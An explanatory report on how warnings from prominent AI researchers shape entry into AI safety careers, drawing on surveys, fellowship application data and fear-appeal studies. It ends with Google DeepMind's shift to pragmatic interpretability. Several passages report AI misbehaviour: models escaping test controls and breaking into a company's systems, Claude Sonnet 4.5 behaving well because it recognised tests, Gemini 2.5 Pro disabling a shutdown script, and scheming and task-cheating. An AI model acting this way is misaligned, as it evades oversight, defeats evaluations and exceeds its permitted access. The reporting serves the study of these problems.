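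Even people who agreed that the problem was very serious, and who knew they could contribute, "rarely change their actions". Students knew that safety was not an established academic field and that they might struggle to publish. Many wanted to know whether they could combine safety with an academic career. Hobbhahn could reassure them a little by naming established academics who worked on it, including Steinhardt and Bowman. In these conversations, the example of well-known researchers showed that a career in safety was possible. Crutzen seems to have given climate engineering the same kind of respectability.

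Concrete suggestions helped most when they were close to what people already did. Hobbhahn would suggest reward design to a student of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and interpretability to someone who studied neural networks. Many people preferred to describe their existing topic in the language of safety rather than change it, and Hobbhahn admits having done the same.

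Career stage also mattered. Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, but they were years away from doing research and might lose interest before then. Doctoral students could follow the technical arguments but had usually committed to a topic. Postdoctoral researchers and professors were the most dismissive, although Hobbhahn spoke to only a handful of professors. Both groups had more to lose by conceding that another problem was more important, and had been hearing exaggerated claims about AI for longer. A doctoral student persuaded by a famous speaker may therefore still have to persuade a sceptical supervisor.

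Practical limits continue to shape people's research after they have entered the field. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mostly to find out why so few of them run studies with human participants. Researchers from all backgrounds agreed that such studies were valuable, though technical researchers tended to value them less and to collaborate less often with other disciplines. The main obstacles were shortages of time, money and people to study, and many respondents also described tensions with their mentors or institutions. The study concerns the choice of a method rather than a problem, but these constraints are much like those on the engineering students whose advisers and grants determined their topics.

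### Students in 2025 and 2026

AI has changed so much since 2022 that today's students may respond differently from earlier ones, but surveys that measure how much named researchers influence machine learning students are hard to find. Recent work has concentrated on jobs. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 28 students, of whom 23 rated their stress about future careers at four or more on a seven-point scale. Worry about AI was much more common than a change of plan, as it was among the medical students who said that AI had put them off radiology. The average score was 3.21 for having left a field, or considering leaving one, because of AI, and 2.61 for avoiding particular courses. Two students worried about AI being used to develop itself, and two wanted to learn more about AI ethics.

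A larger survey of young mathematicians comes closer to testing senior figures' influence, because it began six days after 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a warning. They declared on 11 September 2026 that the aims of AI companies differed profoundly from those of mathematicians. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that they published quickly, without the wide consultation that went into an earlier declaration, because the situation was so urgent. AI could by then solve major open problems in many fields.

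More than 7,000 people had signed within about a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). But young mathematicians were hearing conflicting messages from senior figures. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing, and Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote that the medallists' objections "will not age well".

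Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 people between 17 September and 8 October for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdoctoral researchers. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Of the respondents, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the past couple of months. Romero (2026) adds in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that only 9% of respondents had become more likely to stay and that 77% felt less motivated to do research.

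These are changes in expectations, so a student who went from 95% to 90% sure of staying counts towards the 69.9%. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8% had decided to do so and 56% were undecided. About 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a post that could become permanent.

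The sampling was informal. The three mathematicians asked colleagues elsewhere to forward the questionnaire to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and through group chats at conferences. Nobody knows how many people saw it and ignored it, and those most upset about AI had the strongest reason to respond. Brandenberger and colleagues say it was not a rigorous scientific exercise. With 268 replies, the margin of error for a random sample would be about five or six percentage points either way, but self-selection could bias the results by much more.

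The change also can't be credited to the medallists, because Brandenberger and colleagues asked whether people had seen the declaration and what they thought of it, but not whether it had affected their plans. AI companies had announced ten advances in mathematics and computer science in August, and an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, arrived in September while the survey was in preparation. Students could have worked out for themselves what this might mean for someone whose job is proving theorems.

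### Secure voices and insecure careers

Many respondents resented the prominence of senior figures in the debate. Brandenberger and colleagues began the project partly because the debate's leading voices were famous mathematicians who could speculate "from the safety of a secure job". One respondent was "getting a bit tired of tenured professors pontificating" and thought such declarations did nothing to relieve the next generation's anxiety. Another noticed that the people who predicted a future of explaining AI's proofs mostly already had permanent posts, and doubted that anyone would pay for such work on a large scale. A third pointed out that established professors had proved their ability before AI could replicate their papers, which beginners can no longer do.

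Not all of the hostility came from people who wanted stronger action against AI. One respondent called the declaration "stupid and sad" and thought the medallists should have spent their time studying the Navier–Stokes proof.

These complaints come from the written comments, of which Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half, so they show the range of opinions better than how common each one was. They do point to a weakness in messages from eminent people. A student choosing a career needs to know what hiring committees will reward, and cannot learn that from a medallist's view of the purpose of mathematics. One student asked to hear less from individuals giving their own opinions and more from people who could speak officially for departments, journals and funding agencies.

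AI was already affecting some respondents' choice of problems, mostly through fear of competition. One had lost enthusiasm for at least two projects because it now felt risky to spend two months on a well-known conjecture that an AI might solve in one attempt. Another was unsure what to work on apart from original, unpublished questions. A third spent two weeks on a proof that was wrong, then saw AI find a short correct one, and switched from technical proofs to more conceptual work. None of them mentioned advice from a famous mathematician. Respondents did mention supervisors, including one who expected students to use AI heavily, which left less time for learning the subject slowly.

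A few respondents considered the dangers of AI far more important than the future of mathematics. One had the impression that many "informed and thoughtful people" expected everyone to die within a few years, and felt odd about ticking any of the survey's other worries. This respondent explicitly relied on what knowledgeable people believed, which is how a risk message should work on someone who cannot judge the evidence alone. But the respondent did not mention any plan to work on AI risk.

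Only one of the published comments described a possible move into AI safety. Its writer called this the main career change they would consider if they became "sufficiently worried about existential AI risk" and believed that the move could make a difference. A warning from a senior figure might prompt that worry, but someone would also have to show a mathematician which AI safety problems they could help solve.

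## Warnings of catastrophe from AI's leading researchers, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, several of AI's most famous researchers have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they have disagreed about what a young researcher could usefully do to prevent one.

### What each warning asked for

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, about 25 years ago, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to his work. On April Fools' Day 2022, he published *MIRI Announces New "Death With Dignity" Strategy*, in which he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. Because of the date, readers could treat the post as a joke if they wished.

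Yudkowsky did offer a reason to keep working. He proposed judging a project by how much it raised the log-odds of survival, log₂[*p* / (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability that humanity survives. Doubling *p* adds one bit whether it starts at one in a million or one in a thousand. By this measure, a student who expected everyone to die could still do worthwhile work.

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of more than forty reasons to expect failure. The central one is that researchers must align the first dangerously powerful system at the first attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He also complained that most people in the field chose problems on which they could make visible progress and neglected the ones that would kill everyone. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had told students to start with something tractable, but Yudkowsky thought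 this focus on tractability was leading them astray.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", replied that month in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that the first critical attempt had to succeed, but argued that researchers could learn beforehand from experiments and failures with weaker systems. The disagreement matters greatly to a student choosing a project, because years of modest experiments could add up to a solution if Christiano is right but would mostly be wasted if Yudkowsky is.

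Geoffrey Hinton's warning reached far more people. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. He had come to think that machines might overtake people much sooner than he had expected. Later that month he, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made it harder for supervisors to dismiss the subject as science fiction, though it gave students no specific problem to work on.

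On the day he won a Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, Hinton gave young researchers direct advice, as he had with radiology. He said that many of the best young researchers should work on AI safety, and that governments should make the big companies supply the computing power.

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In March 2023 he was one of more than 1,000 experts who called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research (Fortune, 2023). In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, and by January 2026 he was more hopeful about a technical solution. Fortune (2026) describes his plan for a core model that would have no agenda of its own and would only make honest predictions about how the world works. Engineers could build more capable systems on top of it, or use it to oversee AI agents made by others. Of all these messages,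 this one came closest to giving a student a first problem to work on.

The warnings of September 2026 began with Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was not a senior figure. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese article about researchers who quit AI companies. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" instead of accepting the AI race as inevitable. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

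More senior people then supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes Hubinger admitting that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Christiano, the relative optimist of 2022, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but the public agreement of key people still at the company was new, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

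Coxon was evidently heard despite his lack of standing. He had given up a desirable job, which made him hard to accuse of marketing, and his colleagues supplied the authority he lacked. The timing also helped. In July, OpenAI models had escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, describes the break-in and the resignation as catching the public's attention together. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, add that company chief executives were calling for a slowdown in the same week. A student who became worried that September could have been responding to any of these events.

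### Bengio's letter to the researchers he trained

A month later Bengio wrote a letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), which Transformer published on 8 October. He begins by admitting that for years he had played down the arguments of colleagues who thought they were all building something unsafe. He could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, so he fell into motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe". He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a fix in time.

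Bengio says ChatGPT made him realize that the field was much further along than he had assumed, and he decided to devote his life to reducing the risk. By his account, years of warnings from people he respected had not persuaded him before that. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened earlier. His letter is a similar warning, meant to persuade others.

He first asks his readers to consider honestly whether they should contribute to work that could bring humanity close to disaster. He grants that there are "real reasons to continue" at the frontier companies, the few firms building the most capable models. The main one is that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He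 also rejects the argument that each company must get there first because its rivals would be worse. He concludes that people who truly put safety first should leave.

Bengio then invites his readers to join LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He writes that it lacks time "and people like you". The invitation makes the letter more useful to its readers, but it also makes the letter's effect harder to study. If researchers move to LawZero in 2027, it will be hard to separate the influence of the argument from that of the salary and the new computers. Some of the readers are also Bengio's former doctoral students, so for them the letter is a request from their old supervisor rather than a warning from a famous stranger.

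### Those who stay and those who go

Current employees had made the case for staying at their companies before Bengio wrote. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and John Schulman, another co-author of "Concrete Problems". They shared much of Bengio's worry but wanted to change the rules for every company at once, and they could sign without resigning.

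Hubinger told Coxon that Anthropic was trying its best. Joe Benton, who had worked under Hubinger on Anthropic's safety team, gives a fuller account of the reasoning in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Benton writes that many of his former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. They felt trapped because they might be taking part in enormous harm, but less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

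Bengio concedes that insiders have information outsiders lack, and that information can matter a good deal. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired them in 2026. Korbak had been investigating why one family of models had become harder to monitor through its written reasoning, which few outsiders could have done. He was also the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Outside evaluators therefore depend partly on sympathetic people inside. But Korbak, Wang and Balesni also warn in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak, which makes insiders less useful than Bengio's concession assumes.

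Benton left Anthropic for METR about two weeks before publishing an explanation on 11 September. The decision therefore came before Coxon's resignation and well before Bengio's letter, so neither could have caused it, though Coxon's post prompted Benton to explain it sooner. Coxon planned to leave the industry altogether, so his departure reduced the number of researchers building powerful AI but didn't increase the number working on safety.

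Students who have not yet taken a job give up much less by following Bengio's advice, because they have no salary or shares to lose and are only choosing where to apply. If warnings change anything measurable, it should be where students apply.

### Twentyfold growth at MATS

The best-known figure on entry into AI safety concerns MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in the field. In late 2025 Transformer reported that applications had risen roughly twentyfold in three years. That growth started from a very small base. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes its first full-scale programme, which had 31 fellows. About a third of applicants got in, which implies only 90 to 100 applications, all made before ChatGPT was released.

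By summer 2025 MATS was accepting 4.3% of those who began an application and about 7% of those who finished one. It received 1,454 finished applications, so roughly 2,400 people must have started. That is about 15 times the 2022 figure if one counts finished applications and 25 times if one counts those begun, and "roughly twentyfold" falls between the two. *AI safety undervalues founders* gives a much lower rate for MATS, 1.8 times a year, which would compound to only about sixfold over three years. The totals below, apart from the estimate for 2022, come from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

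| Cohort | Completed applications | Events since the cohort above |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 90–100 | – |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | ChatGPT (November 2022); call for a pause (March 2023); Hinton leaves Google, extinction statement (May 2023) |
| Winter 2025 | 878 | New grants from Coefficient Giving |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | Hinton urges young researchers into safety (October 2024) |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | Bengio founds LawZero (2025) |
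| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | MATS changes its application process |

Applications to MATS grew about 12-fold between the summers of 2022 and 2024, then nearly doubled by the summer of 2026. The famous warnings of 2023 fell within the period of fastest growth, but so did the release of ChatGPT, which came only four to six months before them and, by Bengio's account, prompted one of them. MATS was also new in 2022, and a little-known programme can grow very fast once students hear of it.

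The field was also well funded. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that supports much of it, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer. An average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff, so a fellowship that can lead to a job at such a company would attract applicants even without warnings of extinction. One critic of MATS says that half of its recent fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity. A leader of the programme rejects this. If it is even partly true, though, the warnings cannot have recruited those fellows by persuading them.

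The effect of Hinton's advice to young researchers in October 2024 is easier to isolate, because ChatGPT was by then about two years old. He gave the advice on a day when he had worldwide attention. MATS received 23% more applications for its summer 2025 cohort than for the summer 2024 cohort. The increase for summer 2026 was 52%, with no comparable appeal from Hinton. His advice may still have persuaded some people, but it produced no visible jump in applications. The 52% may also overstate the growth in interest, because MATS made applying easier in 2026, when it first reviewed applications centrally and asked people to choose mentors only at a late stage.

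Application counts also overstate how many people enter the field. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 126 offers among 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%. Between 2022 and 2026, applications grew more than twentyfold while the number of places grew about fourfold. Pranjal Garg, who has been applying for research posts in AI safety, describes the results as "mostly unsuccessful, so far" in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. By 2026, the number of mentors and stipends probably limited entry more than students' lack of concern did, and another warning can do little about that unless it persuades donors to fund more places.

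Job counts better show how far the field departed from its earlier path. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, an analyst fitted a growth curve to the number of people doing technical AI safety work. The curve predicted 484 full-time staff in 2025. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* found 620, or 28% more. If the forecast was sound, ChatGPT, the new money and all the warnings together added about 136 people to a field that was already growing quickly. One analyst's curve is weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise, but it gives some reason to doubt that the warnings of 2023 created the field. Governance may have changed more. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300, though researchers can add the label without changing what they work on. A shift toward governance would fit the warnings, which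 were mostly calls for pauses, treaties and regulators. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

None of these figures can show the effect of the September 2026 messages, because the deadline MATS announced for its autumn cohort was 7 June. MATS took applications for its residency from 25 August to 31 October, from two weeks before Coxon's post until three weeks after Bengio's letter. Daily counts from that period would show whether applications jumped after either message. But most people apply just before a deadline, so the counts would have to be compared with the daily pattern from an earlier year. The residency is also small, taking at most 30 people a year.

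### Fear, and the belief that one can act

Psychologists have studied frightening messages, which they call fear appeals, since the 1950s, mostly in campaigns about smoking, disease and road safety. In the 1990s Kim Witte proposed that people who receive a fear appeal first judge how serious the threat is and whether it applies to them. If it does, they judge efficacy, which means whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think they can act try to control the danger, while those who don't try to control their fear by avoiding the subject or denying the threat.

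*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 participants in total, to measure how frightening messages affect attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Overall, people who received the more frightening message scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations higher than the comparison group (*d* = 0.29). The average recipient therefore scored higher than about 61% of that group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. When the message also told people that they could act effectively, *d* was 0.43, compared with 0.21 when it did not.

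These results suggest that a frightening message with no remedy has a weak effect but does not backfire. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening Communication*, were more pessimistic. They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour, and they found six. In those, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Six experiments are very few, but this report is concerned with behaviour, and people's attitudes are a poor guide to what they do.

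Changing research field is also much harder than any behavior in these experiments. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear worked better for things people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than for things they must keep doing. A career in alignment takes continued effort, so the effect of a warning about AI is probably smaller than 0.29. The effect of efficacy is more likely to carry over, because a student who sees no way to help has little reason to switch.

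The fatalism that Coxon described fits this quite well. In Booth (2026), *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon speaks of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues. They had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, while thinking that the whole thing might well spiral out of control. They did not need another warning, because they already knew about the threat but did not believe that anything they did could change the outcome. But this is one former employee's description of other people's state of mind. Some of them may have stayed because they liked the work, wanted the money or trusted their company, and expressed fatalism because it sounds more sympathetic.

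Hubinger's reply, however honest, gave a high estimate of the threat and said that nobody had a plan. Coxon's thread was more hopeful than the headlines about it, since he was optimistic that companies could agree to slow down, but a 23-year-old choosing a thesis topic has no obvious part in such an agreement. Bengio's letter fits the research best because he names an action that each reader can take and insists that "there is a path". It is unclear whether enough readers believe in LawZero's path, and some critics expect its methods to arrive too late.

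The only evidence of how Yudkowsky's posts affected researchers is testimony, and it is mixed. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit his writings as formative in their decision to join the field. But those writings include two decades of essays and a long Harry Potter fan fiction, much of it more hopeful than the posts of 2022, and the researchers who credit them are all people who joined. Jeffrey Ladish, who also worked on AI risk, answered the April post within days with *Don't Die with Dignity; Instead Play to Your Outs* (2022). An "out" in card games is a card that could still win the hand. Ladish accepted much of the bleak forecast but objected to the attitude that went with it, and wanted people to keep aiming at survival and plan around the ways it could still happen. People whom the posts drove out of the field would have had little reason to write a reply.

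### Senior researchers who disagree

Students have heard the opposite message from equally senior researchers. LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears that AI would threaten humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He has argued that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make advanced AI safe by refining real designs, as they did with jet engines. A student who believes him has good reason to put off working on AI risk until there is a real design to study.

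Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* answers several such "no worry" arguments. He agrees that AI could benefit people immensely if they can control it and coordinate its use, but argues that companies are racing to build systems smarter than people without a reliable way to keep those systems' goals compatible with ours. This puts the burden of proof on the optimist. The jet engine comparison has a weakness, because a bad engine destroys one aeroplane and leaves investigators to study the wreck, while Yudkowsky says AI failures will not be limited and open to study in this way. LeCun would reply that they will be for a long time yet. The break-ins of 2026 make that harder to say about AI agents in general, although the companies survived and learned from them.

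Security specialists take a third position. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". He did not rule out something worse, and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. But if the immediate danger is that agents get into systems they shouldn't, improving security practice is a more achievable first step than solving alignment. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less reassuring about existing defences, because thousands of coordinated agents can keep probing a network in a way that human attackers can't.

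Dinaburg's framing may recruit more students than Hubinger's because it describes a problem with known methods and employers, but it would also send them to different work. Better isolation would help contain a system that is trying to get out, but it wouldn't address why the system tries. "Concrete Problems" involved the same tradeoff ten years earlier, and in both cases it is unclear whether newcomers go on to the harder problem.

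Laureates have taken several sides, so a student can't simply defer to the most eminent researchers. Such disagreement probably weakens every speaker's influence on undecided people, while giving those who already lean one way a famous name to cite.

### Does alarm recruit people to build AI?

An ambitious student who hears a warning that AI could soon overpower humanity also hears that AI is about to become the most powerful technology in history. Some people may mainly hear the part about power. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with getting many people interested in artificial general intelligence, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive for saying so, because Yudkowsky was one of his harshest critics and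 the compliment was barbed. But his claim is consistent with the public record. OpenAI's founders said they were worried about who would control advanced AI, and people who left OpenAI partly over safety went on to found Anthropic.

Fear also seems to have led some people to join AI companies. On 5 October 2026 *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. 不懂经 concludes from the interviews that these researchers had known about the danger all along, and that some had joined because of it, but that they lost trust in the companies' leaders. Coxon describes the same reasoning among people who stayed at Anthropic, who believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first, despite the risk.

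This is good evidence that alarm shaped the founding and self-image of the leading companies, but much weaker evidence about the typical recruit. Eight people who quit and spoke to a magazine are an unusual group, and the pay, the computers and the interesting work would be reason enough for most young engineers to join. In 不懂经's account, Coxon remembers that the job at first felt much like any other mathematical research.

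If warnings draw people into both safety and capabilities research, the net effect on risk depends on how much each kind of researcher changes it. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, estimates that one safety researcher offsets five to ten people who work on making AI more capable. If the ratio is five, a warning does net harm only when more than 83% of the people it recruits go into capabilities research. If it is ten, the threshold rises to 91%.

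Nobody has measured *k*, and Kidd helps to run MATS, which has an obvious interest in a high value. *k* also can't be the same for everyone, since a founder who starts a leading AI company because of a warning may outweigh thousands of ordinary recruits. The best evidence is about founders. The line between the two kinds of work is unclear too, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

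## The rise of mechanistic interpretability and the call to change course

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Interpretability of all kinds was the largest topic among the safety papers that Silva counted.

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, did a great deal to attract these newcomers. In December 2025, he and his team announced that they had stopped pursuing the field's most ambitious goal, and they called on other researchers to join them.

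### A reason to work on it and a place to start

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers. An interpretability researcher picks something the model does and works out which parts of the network produce it. For example, researchers found components called induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Another team traced how GPT-2 Small, an early, tiny language model, completes a sentence about John and Mary with "Mary" rather than "John".

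Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", made mechanistic interpretability attractive. He and his colleagues explained their findings in illustrated essays for the online journal Distill, which even a critic of the field found "always a great pleasure to read". Olah also wrote *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's long-term goals that ends with a section on beauty and curiosity. Students who found Yudkowsky's forecasts paralysing could come to safety research through Olah's essays without first accepting that everyone was likely to die.

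Nanda made the field easier to enter. He explained why the work mattered by listing 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI. At the end of 2022 he published 200 open problems, graded by difficulty. He also wrote free software for reading and altering a model's activations, and mentored fellows at MATS. A student could choose one of the problems, run the experiment on a small model with little computing power, and have a result within weeks.

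The reasons and the starter projects came from the same people at about the same time, so a count of newcomers cannot separate their effects. But the ease of the projects clearly influenced what people studied within the field. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique, points out that researchers first took up induction heads because they were easy to study. The supply of experiments may also partly explain why most AI safety research is empirical. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that more than 80% of full-time safety researchers do empirical work, although Yudkowsky and others had argued for years that the hardest problems were theoretical. A fairer test of Nanda's influence would compare how many newcomers took up the problems on his list with how many took up similar problems he left out.

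Newcomers mention both attractions. *The Field at a Glance* (2026), one beginner's notes on how to contribute, calls the field "young, accessible, and full of opportunities" and arguably one of the most crucial and neglected parts of AI safety. The notes draw heavily on Nanda's writing, but also on conversations with several Yale professors. The writer also complains of "a lot of slop", including wrong conclusions and tests that look more impressive than they are. This is a drawback of making a field easy to enter, because a beginner can produce a plausible explanation of a network much faster than anyone can check it.

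### What the DeepMind team gave up

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained why their team had spent the past year moving away from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a neural network completely. They now preferred a "pragmatic" approach that starts from a specific safety problem and uses whatever method solves it. They acknowledged that much of this work was no longer mechanistic interpretability and did not mind what people called it.

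They had also cut back their work on sparse autoencoders, which had occupied much of their 2024. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a network packs many concepts into overlapping sets of them, a problem called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to pull the concepts apart. It approximates a list of activations *x* as

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

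where each *d* is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, each *f* gives the strength of that concept, and nearly all of the *f*s are zero. Researchers judged their autoencoders by how close *x̂* came to *x* for a given number of non-zero terms. Nanda and colleagues found designs that improved this score, but they could not say how small the error had to be before the method became useful.

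The team learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that a classifier built on these concepts would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget specific knowledge, but they were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team concluded that the technique was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

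An example from Anthropic was especially important to their argument. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model was working, a technique called steering. This made the model less aware of the test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method, and the researchers succeeded with only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model.

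In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. The DeepMind team hardly needed to look inside the model to find the cause. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

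### What they asked others to do

Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers begin with a goal that would help AI development go well, then find a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress toward that goal. For example, someone who wants to be able to test future models might look for a current model that behaves differently when tested and try to stop it from doing so. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

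The team still makes room for curiosity-driven work but sets a deadline for it. It tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising and drops those that show no sign of working. It advises people who reach their deadline without a proxy task to extend the project once at most. It also warns that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but miss real deception.

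Their advice on where to start would make the biggest difference to students. They do not consider toy models, or tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, generally useful settings, because experimenters can easily end up studying quirks that larger models do not share. They say good projects on small models are possible but need a stronger justification. This rules out many of the low-compute exercises that earlier recruits used to learn the subject. The team instead suggests that early-stage researchers choose a provisional task on a more realistic model, explore it for a few days and then reconsider. Simple methods also need less computing power, so people outside the large companies can use them.

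The team gave two main reasons for the change. First, models had become much more interesting to study because they now showed behaviour that earlier models had not, such as scheming and cheating on tasks. Second, the team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools. Other parts of a network also compensate when a researcher disables a component, which makes it hard to see what the component did.

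The advice also depends on how soon the work has to pay off. The team wants results within about ten years. It particularly values work that would help within two to five years, because it takes seriously the chance that artificial general intelligence will arrive by then. It acknowledges that someone confident that this is much further away would feel less urgency, but it thinks frequent tests speed up progress in any case.

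They wanted more people who shared their goals, in universities as well as companies, to take the pragmatic approach, and wrote "we call on people to join us". They described ambitious work as one bet among several and thought an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere, but they did not say that such work was useless or should stop. A student who heard only that DeepMind had abandoned mechanistic interpretability would have missed this qualification. The headline was easy to spread, and Nanda repeated the argument the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

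### Objections to the call

People who still want full understanding argue that tests of behaviour will eventually stop being enough. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious programme in the same month, partly because an outside observer may be unable to tell two explanations of a model's behaviour apart. In the Sonnet 4.5 example, a model can score 0% either because it is aligned or because it recognises the test. Steering worked in that case, but a researcher who knows only roughly what a steering vector does cannot be sure it will work on a more capable model.

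Nanda and colleagues reply that proxy tasks can test understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers tried to discover it. Nanda and colleagues would welcome a complicated method from the ambitious programme if it outperformed other methods on tasks like this. That standard is reasonable for a method that is nearly ready, but it could be harsh for a theory that needs ten more years before it can outperform other methods.

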